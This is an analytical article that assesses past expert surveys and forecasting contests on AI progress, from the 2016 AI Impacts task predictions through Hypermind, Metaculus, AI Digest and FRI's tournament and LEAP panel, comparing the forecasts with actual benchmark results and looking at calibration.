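In 2016 the pooled forecast gave 20 of the 32 tasks at least an even chance of being achieved within ten years, by mid-2026. The grades below are editorial judgements, like those for the 2007 panel. Zhang and colleagues provide evidence up to early 2022 for four of the games. Most other grades are based on well-known products, which nobody has tested against the survey's exact wording. "Not shown" means no public evidence suggests a laboratory could do the task.

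| Task | 50% date | Grade | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2019 | Not shown | Still undone in early 2022 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Reached | Pluribus beat top players in 2019 |
| Fold laundry | 2022 | Not shown | Speed |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | 2022 | Doubtful | AlphaStar fell just short |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 2022 | Doubtful | Writing a sorting program may not count |
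| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 2023 | Doubtful | The usual test allows two hours |
| Answer short factual questions | 2023 | Reached | Chatbots with web search |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 2024 | Reached | The bar is a typical person |
| Translate like an amateur | 2024 | Reached | The bar is an unskilled bilingual |
| Provide phone banking | 2024 | Doubtful | Must not annoy customers more than staff do |
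| Write simple Python code | 2024 | Reached | Routine for language models |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | Not shown | "Any" set, without special hardware |
| Outperform testers on all Atari games | 2025 | Reached | Agent57 passed a 57-game test in 2020 |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 2025 | Doubtful | Must fool an expert listener |
| One-shot learning | 2025 | Doubtful | Unknown training data |
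| Group new objects | By 2026 | Reached | No pass mark |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | Reached | Chatbots do this easily |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | Reached | Chatbots with web search |
| Learn to translate speech from subtitled films | 2026 | Doubtful | Existing systems use other data too |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 2026 | Reached | Only "good answers" required |

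Of the twenty tasks, ten were clearly reached, seven are doubtful and three have not been shown. Six of the nine tasks that involve language or speech were clearly reached, but neither of the two that need hands was. The researchers also got the order wrong. They expected Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers of blocks with a catapult, to be reached first. Four of the ten tasks they expected soonest were clearly reached, compared with six of the ten they expected later.

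AI can already do at least two of the 12 tasks with later dates. One is the filmed scene, and the other is the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. Respondents expected AI to match the best Putnam entrants by 2050, but by late 2025 the best mathematical models were outscoring the top human entrants on past papers. On the fixed-years form, the typical respondent in 2016 gave AI a 5% chance of matching the best entrants within ten years.

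### How good were the probabilities?

The respondents gave each of the 20 tasks at least a 50% chance of being done. If every chance had been exactly 50%, the expected number done would be ten, so ten out of 20 is not necessarily a poor result.

Zhang and colleagues published answers that allow a better check for 14 of the 20 tasks. Respondents given the fixed-years form put the average chance of a task being feasible within ten years at between 36%, for the history essay, and 80%, for Angry Birds. Added together, the averages imply that 7.4 of the 14 tasks would become feasible in that time. Seven clearly did and four more are doubtful, so the group's total was about right or slightly too cautious.

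The fixed-probabilities form did worse. The typical respondent was at least 90% sure that six of the 14 tasks would be feasible within ten years: laundry, grouping, phone banking, Angry Birds, StarCraft and poker. Only grouping and poker clearly became feasible in that time, whereas a well-calibrated forecaster would expect to be wrong about fewer than one of the six. Grace and colleagues leave open which of the two forms is more accurate. These results are some evidence that the other form, which produces later dates, looks better for these tasks, though the sample is tiny and the tasks are related.

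In an earlier check, Zhang and colleagues used the pooled curves to simulate 10,000 possible histories up to January 2022 and counted the arrivals in each. The 2016 forecasts implied about 3.9 arrivals on average, with a 95% range of one to seven. Two had occurred, poker and Atari. The gap was too small to show that the forecasts were wrong.

The Atari date also depends heavily on the pooling method. Zhang and colleagues pooled the 2016 answers by taking the median of each of the gamma curve's two parameters, and obtained a 50% date of late 2033. The original method, which averages the probabilities, gave 2025. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published Agent57 in March 2020, so the 2025 date was five years too late and the 2033 date more than 13.

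### Why people can reasonably disagree about the grades

In 2016, as in later rounds, a task counted as "feasible" if a leading laboratory could do it within a year, even if nobody had deployed it. An AI phone operator could therefore count before any bank used one, and a bank's failed attempt wouldn't show that the task was impossible. When the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts in 2025 that it had linked to a new voice bot, that was evidence about the bot it used rather than about what the best laboratory could have built.

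For the same reason, it is almost impossible to prove that a task is infeasible. Academic groups with modest computing power have won most of the Angry Birds contests, and as of 2022 no large company had made a serious attempt. A company might have succeeded, though the organisers thought not because they considered deep learning badly suited to the game. Similarly, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top 0.15% of StarCraft players on the European server in 2019, and might have beaten the very best with another year of work.

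Limiting the training data for a task can push back its forecast date by many years. One of the 12 later tasks is to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played. Respondents expected this in 2034, even though DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the best players, before the survey began. AlphaGo had probably played 100 million games against itself, while Lee had played perhaps 50,000 in his life.

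For a whole occupation, the definition requires machines to do the work "better and more cheaply" than people. The 2016 respondents expected machines to reach this point for truck drivers by 2027. A truck that drives more safely than a person but needs costly sensors and remote staff would not meet the definition.

Small wording changes also make rounds harder to compare. The LEGO robot had to use non-specialised hardware in 2016 but "specialized" hardware in 2019, which makes the task easier unless the 2019 wording is a misprint. The high-school essay became a ten-page college essay, which is harder. A novel "good enough" for the *New York Times* best-seller list became one that reaches it, which also depends on having a publisher and some luck.

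Zhang and colleagues tried to solve the larger problem by asking when each task would be "achieved and made public". Forecasts worded this way are much easier to grade, but a task can fail just because nobody bothered to do it and publish the result. The wording should also lead people to give later dates even if their opinions haven't changed.

### Did researchers change their minds by 2019?

Despite the harder test, 13 of the 18 tasks in both surveys had an earlier pooled date in 2019 than in 2016. The date moved 29 years earlier for the Putnam competition and 25 years earlier for a best-selling novel. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as greater optimism, although their significance tests gave conflicting results on whether the overall change is real.

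The change looks smaller when the answers from the two forms are separated. On the fixed-probabilities form, the typical 50% date moved earlier for only seven tasks (research mathematics, the Putnam competition, the novel, a hit song, speech transcription, reading aloud and Atari) and later for the other 11. On the fixed-years form, the typical chance within ten years rose for all 18 tasks, including from 25% to 60% for one-shot learning.

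Part of that rise is natural, since ten years from the 2019 survey ends more than three years later than ten years from the 2016 survey. But the periods offered had also changed, so that ten years was the shortest option in 2016 (10, 20 and 50 years) and the longest in 2019 (1, 5 and 10 years). Respondents who took the options as a hint about what is reasonable would have given a higher probability for ten years in 2019. Much of the apparent optimism about tasks may therefore come from the change in periods.

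Zhang and colleagues also compared answers from the same people over time, which avoids differences between samples. They wrote again to all 352 respondents from 2016, and 84 replied, of whom 49 had given usable answers about HLMI in the earlier survey. The definition of HLMI was unchanged. The year by which this group gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076, and its estimated chance of HLMI by 2030 fell from about 3% to under 2%. With so few people, a shift of this size could easily be due to chance (the tests gave p-values of around 0.1).

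The shift came almost entirely from the 22 people given fixed years, whose typical estimate of the chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. The 27 people given fixed probabilities moved slightly earlier, with their typical estimate of the wait for a 50% chance falling from 47 years to 40. So there was no general change of mind in either direction. The group was also slightly unrepresentative, because people with first degrees from Asia, who tend to give earlier dates, were less likely to reply.

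On narrower tasks, 41 people answered both times, with fewer than ten pairs of answers for any one task. Those given the fixed-probabilities form predicted longer waits in 2019 than before, which may only reflect the harder test. Either way, these people did not become more optimistic about tasks, though the new sample seemed to.

Zhang and colleagues found no link between when a researcher expected AI to do particular tasks and when they expected human-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The outcomes of the 20 tasks are therefore of limited use in judging HLMI forecasts. If someone's early dates for tasks prove right, that is a reason to trust their next forecast about tasks, but it doesn't show which HLMI date to believe.

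### Paid tasks, and the choice of experts

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked about all the tasks people are paid to do, rather than particular ones. In the summer of 2018, they approached randomly chosen attendees at two large AI conferences in Stockholm and one on human-level AI in Prague. They received 164 complete answers, 45 of them from Prague. The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of paid tasks, and that this would rise to 40% in five years and 60% in ten.

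These figures are difficult to use. The answers ranged from 0% to 100%, so the experts disagreed widely even about what machines could do at the time. Nobody has since tested AI on a full list of paid tasks, so the 40% for 2023 can't be checked, and the 60% for 2028 probably won't be either. The question also counts each distinct task once, regardless of how many people do it.

The respondents' answers were slightly inconsistent. If the share rises steadily from 40% after five years to 60% after ten, it reaches 50% after seven and a half years. But when Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked directly how long it would take to have an even chance of reaching 50%, the median answer was ten years.

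That question was one of five about larger shares of paid work, some concerning many separate AI systems together and others a single, broadly capable one. The Prague attendees gave earlier dates on all five. The researchers modeled the logarithm of each person's predicted wait, allowing for occupation, region and gender. If the logarithms are natural, as assumed here and for the multipliers below, a coefficient *b* for attending the Prague conference multiplies the wait by e^*b*. For the most demanding scenario, *b* was −0.774, which gives a multiplier of 0.46, so the wait was less than half as long.

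| Share of paid tasks, and system | Median wait for a 50% chance, all respondents | Prague attendees' wait, relative to others | Their gap between 10% and 90% dates, relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, separate systems | 10 years | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 90%, separate systems | 25 years | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 90%, one system | 32.5 years | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 99%, separate systems | 50 years | 0.54 | 0.54 |
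| 99%, one system | 50 years | 0.46 | 0.47 |

Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that the Prague attendees were more optimistic and less uncertain. They were less uncertain in years, but about as uncertain as everyone else relative to how far ahead they were looking. In most rows, their gap and their wait are both shorter by about the same proportion, as they would be if the attendees had simply halved the time to every date.

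People who go to a conference on human-level AI may know more about the subject, or they may go because they already believe it is near. The survey can't separate these explanations. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the groups recruited at events on artificial general intelligence also gave the earliest dates, and they supplied over 40% of the answers. An organiser's choice of venue can therefore move the headline date by decades.

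Fifteen of the 164 respondents gave at least one date more than 5,000 years away. The researchers took such dates to mean "never" and left them out of the calculation, which makes the group's dates earlier than if sceptics were included, as AI Impacts does.

Forecasters' breadth of expertise may affect their forecasts less than whether they have a stake in the answer. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh in which the median date for human-level AI was 2065 among robotics researchers, 2061 among other AI researchers, and 2039 among readers of an online article about a poker program.

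When a forecast's date has not yet arrived, it is safest to report each group separately. For narrower tasks, the track record gives some guidance. The 2016 respondents were machine-learning authors, and their clearest misses among the 20 tasks include the two that depend on robot hands. People who build robots, who were not surveyed, might have predicted a later date for laundry. Experts in any field can also be overconfident. Gruetzemacher and colleagues included four questions about the near future, such as whether fully self-driving cars would be available by the end of 2021. Of the 157 respondents they classed as experts, 41 answered at least one with 0% or 100%.

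## Forecasting contests on vision benchmarks

Forecasting contests give people a reason to be more careful than in a survey, where a respondent who answers 0% or 100% loses nothing by being wrong. The organisers choose a number that will be known on a fixed date, such as the best score on a vision benchmark on 30 June 2022. Each entrant submits a full probability distribution over the possible values, and the organisers reward the entrants whose distributions best fit the result. AI Impacts, by contrast, has to estimate each survey respondent's distribution by fitting a curve to three answers.

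The Brier score suits yes-or-no questions. For numerical questions, many contests use a logarithmic score instead. Suppose a benchmark runs from 0 to 100, and someone who knows nothing about it gives 1% to each one-point range. The contest divides the probability an entrant gave to the range containing the result by this 1% baseline, and the score is the logarithm of that ratio. The baseline itself scores zero. An entrant who gave that range 5% has a ratio of 5 and a positive score, while one who gave it 0.1% has a ratio of 0.1 and a negative score. A narrow distribution can score highly, but it risks a very low score if the result falls outside it.

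### Steinhardt's contest on Hypermind

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, opened a forecasting contest in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Entrants predicted the best result on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

Two of the four benchmarks test vision. Something Something v2 consists of short videos of people handling everyday objects, and the system has to name the action, such as pushing something from left to right. The other uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, including ships and frogs. An attacker alters the pixels, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make the system misclassify the picture. The score is the share of pictures that the system still gets right. The remaining two, for language models, are the MMLU examination and MATH, a set of problems from high-school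 mathematics competitions.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |

Video recognition improved slightly faster than the forecasters expected, and robustness to attack slightly more slowly. Both results were towards the edge of the forecast distribution but still inside the 90% interval. The MMLU and MATH results were outside it. If the intervals had been well calibrated and the four results independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been

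1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 5%.

The real chance was somewhat higher, because better language models raise the scores on both MMLU and MATH.

The size of the error on MATH depended on the timing of one announcement. On 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts resolved, Google announced Minerva, a language model trained for mathematics, which raised the best score from about 7% to 50.3%. If Google had waited until July, the forecast would have been slightly too high. Timing does not explain the errors in the forecasts for later years. The forecasters expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so nearly all the progress they had spread over four years took about ten months.

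The forecasters could revise their predictions for the following year. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best scores in June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Hypermind's new distribution for MATH included the result, but its distribution for MMLU was again far too low. Its median for MMLU had been 72.5% in July 2022, when Steinhardt estimated that combining the strengths of two existing models would give 74.2%. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, predicted both scores well with about the same information. One reader of the review suspected that Hypermind had included old forecasts that nobody had updated.

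Results on the vision benchmarks did not jump in the same way. By 2024, the best published accuracy was about 74% on CIFAR-10 under adversarial attack and just under 78% on Something Something v2.

### The limit on uncertainty

Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution could be on some questions. One entrant commented on Steinhardt's review that the limit had "massively constrained some predictions". For example, if an entrant's 90% interval for a score was 45% to 75%, the interface might have accepted nothing wider than 50% to 65%. The interface would then make the entrant look overconfident.

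The limit on the width of forecasts is a reasonable excuse for missing the MMLU result but a poor one for MATH. An experienced forecaster who entered the contest thought there was a 40% chance that, without the limit, his 90% interval for MMLU would have contained the result. On MATH he hadn't used all the width available, and he thought the result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

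Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score, using software that allowed any shape of distribution. The group gave about a 75% chance that the score would be no higher than 50.3% in 2026, but the score reached that level in 2022. So better-paid forecasters with more time and no limit on the width of their distributions also underestimated progress on MATH.

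The contest offered $5,000 per benchmark for all four years, which 60 to 70 people shared, so the average payment was only about $20 per question. A fixed prize pool discourages entrants from explaining their reasoning, since a rival who learns from it can take some of the money.

### The Metaculus tournament

Metaculus ran a larger contest with much more on vision. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, commissioned the forecasts in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyses the 69 of 111 questions that had resolved by June 2023.

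For each question, Prieto looked up the percentile of the forecast distribution at which the result fell. If forecasters have no bias, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. A statistical test detected no departure from an even spread across all 69 questions, but the forecasters erred in opposite directions on different kinds of questions. They underestimated progress on benchmarks, where results tended to fall at high percentiles, and overestimated computing power and the number of publications, where results tended to fall at low ones. They also overestimated economic indicators slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance.

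Prieto suggests that AI may have been improving faster than the attention and hardware devoted to it, but doubts that all the measures were relevant. Several questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations instead of training AI. The worst miss on hardware was for graphics performance per dollar in January 2022, which was only a third of the forecast, mainly because a chip shortage and demand from cryptocurrency miners had pushed up the price of graphics cards.

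The crowd expected about 19,700 new computer vision preprints in the year to January 2022, but researchers posted about 17,200. Forecasters seem to have assumed that the exponential growth of earlier years would continue.

The tournament's forecasts were only moderately informative. Their average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site, and about 30% of them did no better than spreading the probability evenly. Prize money evidently didn't guarantee good forecasts, though the questions may have been harder than most. Prieto found no sign that more forecasters or a shorter time until questions resolved improved the score. Each question already had 25 to 100 forecasters, and adding more may not help much at that point. An earlier Metaculus series, with top forecasters and AI safety experts, averaged 1.766, but on only 11 numerical questions.

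### Nineteen questions about vision

Of the 69 resolved questions, 19 were about vision benchmarks. The table shows how many results were above, within or below the middle half of the forecast distribution. If the crowd were well calibrated, about a quarter of the results would fall above that range and a quarter below.

| Result due | Questions | Above the middle half | Within it | Below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
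| June 2021 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| January 2022 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| February 2023 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 19 | 10 | 8 | 1 |

The vision forecasts were therefore too low, but mostly on questions that resolved soon. One would expect the opposite if the distant future were harder to predict. The likely cause is that a benchmark record usually stays the same for months and then jumps. On COCO, the main benchmark for object detection, the middle half of the forecast for June 2021 ran only from 57.3 to 57.6, roughly the record at the time. A better system appeared about a month after forecasting closed, and the result was 58.7. The crowd had almost ruled out this improvement, although it was small and in line with the trend of previous years. The pattern could also be partly luck, since there were only 19 questions, many about the same benchmarks.

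The crowd did better on a longer-range COCO forecast. COCO measures average precision, which rises as systems find more of the objects, draw tighter boxes around them and report fewer that aren't there. For the COCO record in February 2023, Metaculus (2021) shows a median forecast of 62.8 and a result of 65.4. The record had risen to 58.7 about a month before forecasting closed in April 2021, so the crowd expected a gain of about four points in under two years, and the actual gain was nearly seven. The tournament used a weighted version of the forecast for scoring, and the middle half of that version, from 60.9 to 66.2, included the result.

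The ImageNet result also beat the forecast. In Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art performance on image classification on ImageNet be*, the forecast for January 2022 was 87% and the result was 88.3%.

Two composite indices did not follow this pattern. For the same date, Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index* (2021) shows a forecast of 124 and a result of 121.13, and Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Object Detection Performance Index* (2021) shows a forecast of 128 and a result of 124.32. Each index combines several benchmarks, so a lack of progress on some can offset a jump on another. The image classification result is uncertain, because the data used to score the tournament give 123.7, marginally above the weighted forecast of 123.5. The object detection result was below its forecast in both versions of the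 data.

### ImageNet in December 2026

Metaculus' *What will the be the state-of-the-art performance on image classification on ImageNet* (2020) is one of the site's longest vision forecasts. It covers the best top-1 accuracy (the share of pictures for which a system's first answer is correct) on 14 December 2026. Forecasting opened six years before that date and drew 78 people. It has now closed, and Metaculus has scheduled the resolution for 13 December.

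In late 2025, Metaculus showed a forecast of 93.7% accuracy on ImageNet, which now looks too high. The best accuracy listed in CodeSOTA's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026) was 91.0% in May 2026, for a model that Google had introduced in 2022. Reaching 93.7% would require eliminating 30% of the remaining errors (2.7 of 9 percentage points), some of which are due to wrong or debatable labels in ImageNet. However, CodeSOTA is an unofficial list with only 22 results, so it may have missed a higher one.

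Record-keeping has become harder in general. Papers with Code, a site with about 1,500 leaderboards where forecasters checked results, shut down in July 2025, according to Coursera's *Papers With Code*. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) describes a successor that a member of Hugging Face's open-source team launched in May 2026. A six-year forecasting question about a leaderboard therefore also depends on the leaderboard lasting six years.

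Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index* includes a question for the same December date. An older copy, from about November 2024, has a median of 207, with the middle half from 173 to 259. The index was at about 129 in February 2023, after rising eight points in 20 months. At that pace it would be just under 150 in December 2026. It may have risen faster since February 2023, but to reach even 173 by the question's date, its total gain would have to be more than twice what that pace implies.

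If both forecasts fail in this way, the crowd will have underestimated progress in vision over a few months and overestimated it over six years. Saturation would explain much of this. Extrapolating a steady trend works well while a benchmark has plenty of room to improve, but gains shrink as systems approach the maximum score, and researchers move on to other tests.

Metaculus has an open forecast on when image recognition will withstand adversarial attacks. In June 2026, a list on the site gave 13 November 2027 as the estimated date. Slow progress in robustness on CIFAR-10 is a reason to doubt that date, though the forecast uses a different test.

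### Forecasts for 2025 that were too high

By 2025, many forecasters had learned to expect rapid progress. AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, ran a forecasting survey for that year with 421 participants. The research institute Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Participants were scored and ranked on a leaderboard, which made the survey close to a contest. They were an unusual group, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, much earlier than the AI Impacts respondents did.

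The last column of the table gives the share of participants' 80% intervals that contained the result.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Intervals that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
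| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and for public concern were too high. Participants expected SWE-bench scores to climb towards 90% because companies were working hard on that benchmark. Epoch AI was puzzled that scores didn't rise that far, and doubted that faulty questions were the reason. But in February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. These faults may explain part of the shortfall.

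The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. During the survey period, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among participants who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. These errors largely cancelled in the combined forecast.

Of the five benchmarks, OSWorld is the closest to a pure vision test, since its tasks include working with what is on a computer screen. Cautious participants thought language models would struggle with images. Epoch AI considers this argument overstated because a system can do many of the tasks without using the graphical interface, which also makes a high score weak evidence of good vision.

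Participants' 80% intervals were surprisingly well calibrated for the five benchmarks, with 557 of 684 (81%) containing the result. This calculation may use an earlier OSWorld result of 66.3%, which Epoch AI later corrected. For revenue and public concern, only 65% of intervals contained the result. Intervals were optional, and fewer than half of the participants gave usable ones, so those who did may have been the more careful forecasters.

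In *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster reviews mid-January predictions for 2026 and reports that the one for the 50% time horizon on software tasks already seemed clearly too low by early March.

### Intervals that cannot all be right

Overconfidence can sometimes be detected before a result is known. In November 2024 the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini invited readers to make 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, on subjects from laundry robots to the value of AI companies. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) examined the readers' 90% intervals before the outcomes were known.

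One question asked what share of human participants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Carlini found that at most half of the respondents could be right, whatever the result. For example, suppose ten people give 90% confidence intervals, with four intervals between 50% and 75%, three between 80% and 92%, and three between 94% and 99%. These ranges don't overlap, so at most four of the ten intervals can contain the result, whereas about nine would if all ten people were well calibrated.

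Carlini reports overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AGI soon and among those who thought language models would never be useful. Anyone could have avoided it by answering "0% to 100%", but most chose much narrower ranges. His method can't identify which individuals are overconfident, since the widest intervals may be perfectly good. His readers also had no money at stake. The AI Digest participants, whose benchmark intervals held up well, probably had an easier task because they were forecasting only one year ahead and had recent scores to work from.

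### Metaculus's dates for general AI

Metaculus also has forecasts for two definitions of general AI, both more specific than most. In late July 2026, the median date was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900 forecasters).

For the weaker milestone, a single system must pass four tests:

- convince judges that it is human in a text conversation of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest;
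- score at least 90% on a test of ambiguous pronouns;
- match the top quarter of American students on the mathematics part of a college admission exam, working from images of the pages;
- learn to explore every room of the first level of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the picture on the screen, with less than 100 hours of play.

The stronger milestone requires the system to hold a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine and can send it pictures and sound. The system must also average at least 90% on MMLU, with no subject below 75%, and solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. It must also be able to control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from written instructions.

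Both milestones are much narrower than HLMI, so the dates aren't comparable with those from AI Impacts. The weaker milestone could also be met late, because the Loebner Prize last took place in 2019 and a system that could pass all four tests won't count until somebody arranges for it to take them. The model car is probably a bigger obstacle to the stronger milestone than the examinations, because it requires the combination of sight and manual skill that robots still lacked when the 2016 survey's date for LEGO assembly passed.

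## Experts and superforecasters on the same questions

AI Impacts surveys only researchers, and Hypermind's contest was open to anyone, so their results can't show whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting matters more. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an American organisation that studies forecasting methods, asks specialists and superforecasters the same questions. It first did so on a large scale in 2022, and the outcomes of some of those forecasts are now known.

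### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Each person first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in a team of only experts or only superforecasters, and later in a mixed team. In the last stage, participants read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts throughout, and prizes rewarded persuasive reasons as well as accuracy.

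The organisers hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would combine into shared estimates. The two groups did not converge in most risk categories, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, which FRI scored in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened on four AI questions:

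| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

QuALITY tests whether a system can answer questions about long passages of text. The Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school pupils.

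Scored as four yes-or-no forecasts, the experts' probabilities have an average Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters' 0.82, both worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. But the same improvement in language models drove all four results, so the errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. The forecasts also closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

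The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about AI, but they may not have understood it better. Specialists may simply expect more of the technologies in their own field, which makes their forecasts more accurate when progress is fast. The experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters on climate technology, and this made them less accurate. For 2024, the median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

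Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the group's median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend rule. FRI points out that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which favors such rules. The no-change rule would have failed badly on MATH, however.

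FRI also hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose views on long-run risks to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and those views were all close to zero. Zhang and colleagues had also found no link between the dates researchers predicted for narrow tasks and for human-level machines. The next large set of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

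### How the monthly panel works

In June 2025 FRI began questioning a standing panel, known as LEAP, about AI roughly once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and reports the first three waves. The panel had 339 experts in those waves: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The organisers sought people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited scientists and technical staff at leading companies. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

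Each wave has five or six questions, with background information and past figures where they exist. Experts receive about $167 per survey, and FRI adds prizes for accuracy under proper scoring rules. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster 90.

Panellists give a probability for a yes-or-no event. For a quantity, they usually give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, the values they think the result has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. FRI can therefore see how unsure each panellist is, whereas Skouson could see this only when a panellist split an answer between periods.

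Panellists also explain their forecasts in writing. Experts' explanations averaged 92 words. FRI awards prizes for the best ones and keeps its criteria secret so that nobody can write to please the judges. Some answers lead to new questions, as when panellists listed the cognitive limitations of AI in their own words and the organisers turned the most common answers into a forecasting question for the next wave, according to one organiser in a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

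The mix of respondents differed from the mix of people invited. Employees of top AI laboratories made up 18% of the invitation list but only 8% of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about the risks of AI, made up 14% of the list and 28% of respondents. When Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to under-represented groups, the main results hardly changed. Reweighting can't correct for any differences in opinion between the laboratory staff who declined and the few who accepted.

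### What the panel expected by 2030

In the first three waves, the median expert gave these central forecasts:

| Measure | Recent level | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| US work hours in which people use generative AI | 4.1% | 18% |
| US ride-hailing trips in autonomous vehicles | – | 20% |
| Best score on FrontierMath | – | 75% |
| Share of US electricity used for AI | 1% | 7% |
| Adults who use AI for companionship every day | 6% | 15% |
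| Private investment in AI worldwide | $130 billion | $260 billion |

The ride-hailing forecast comes closest to testing vision, though none of these measures does so directly. A driverless car has to recognise whatever is around it, but the share of trips also depends on permits, prices and how many cars a company can build. Eight of Skouson's 11 panellists expected self-driving in mixed traffic to mature by 2030, which could happen even if human drivers still handle four in five ride-hailing trips.

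A low baseline may have reduced the work-hours forecast. Panellists saw a past level of 2%, taken from an early version of a study whose later version implies about 4.1%. Those who reasoned in multiples of the baseline would probably have given a higher forecast if they had seen the later figure.

The experts were divided about mathematics too. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The top quarter of experts gave at least 81% and the bottom quarter at most 30%, a split that Sarma and colleagues cite. The forecast comes from LEAP's second wave, which surveyed 277 experts from 18 August to 15 September 2025 (*Wave 2*, 2025).

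### How sure the panellists were

A quarter of the experts gave a central forecast that AI would assist with 9% of work hours or less in 2030, and another quarter gave 30% or more. The typical expert's own uncertainty was almost as wide as this disagreement between experts, with a 25th percentile of 9% and a 75th percentile of 28%. That range covers only half of the expert's probability, so a 90% interval would be much wider.

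To compare doubt with disagreement, Murphy and colleagues fit a distribution to each expert's three values and pool the distributions. The variance of the pool then splits into two parts:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means.

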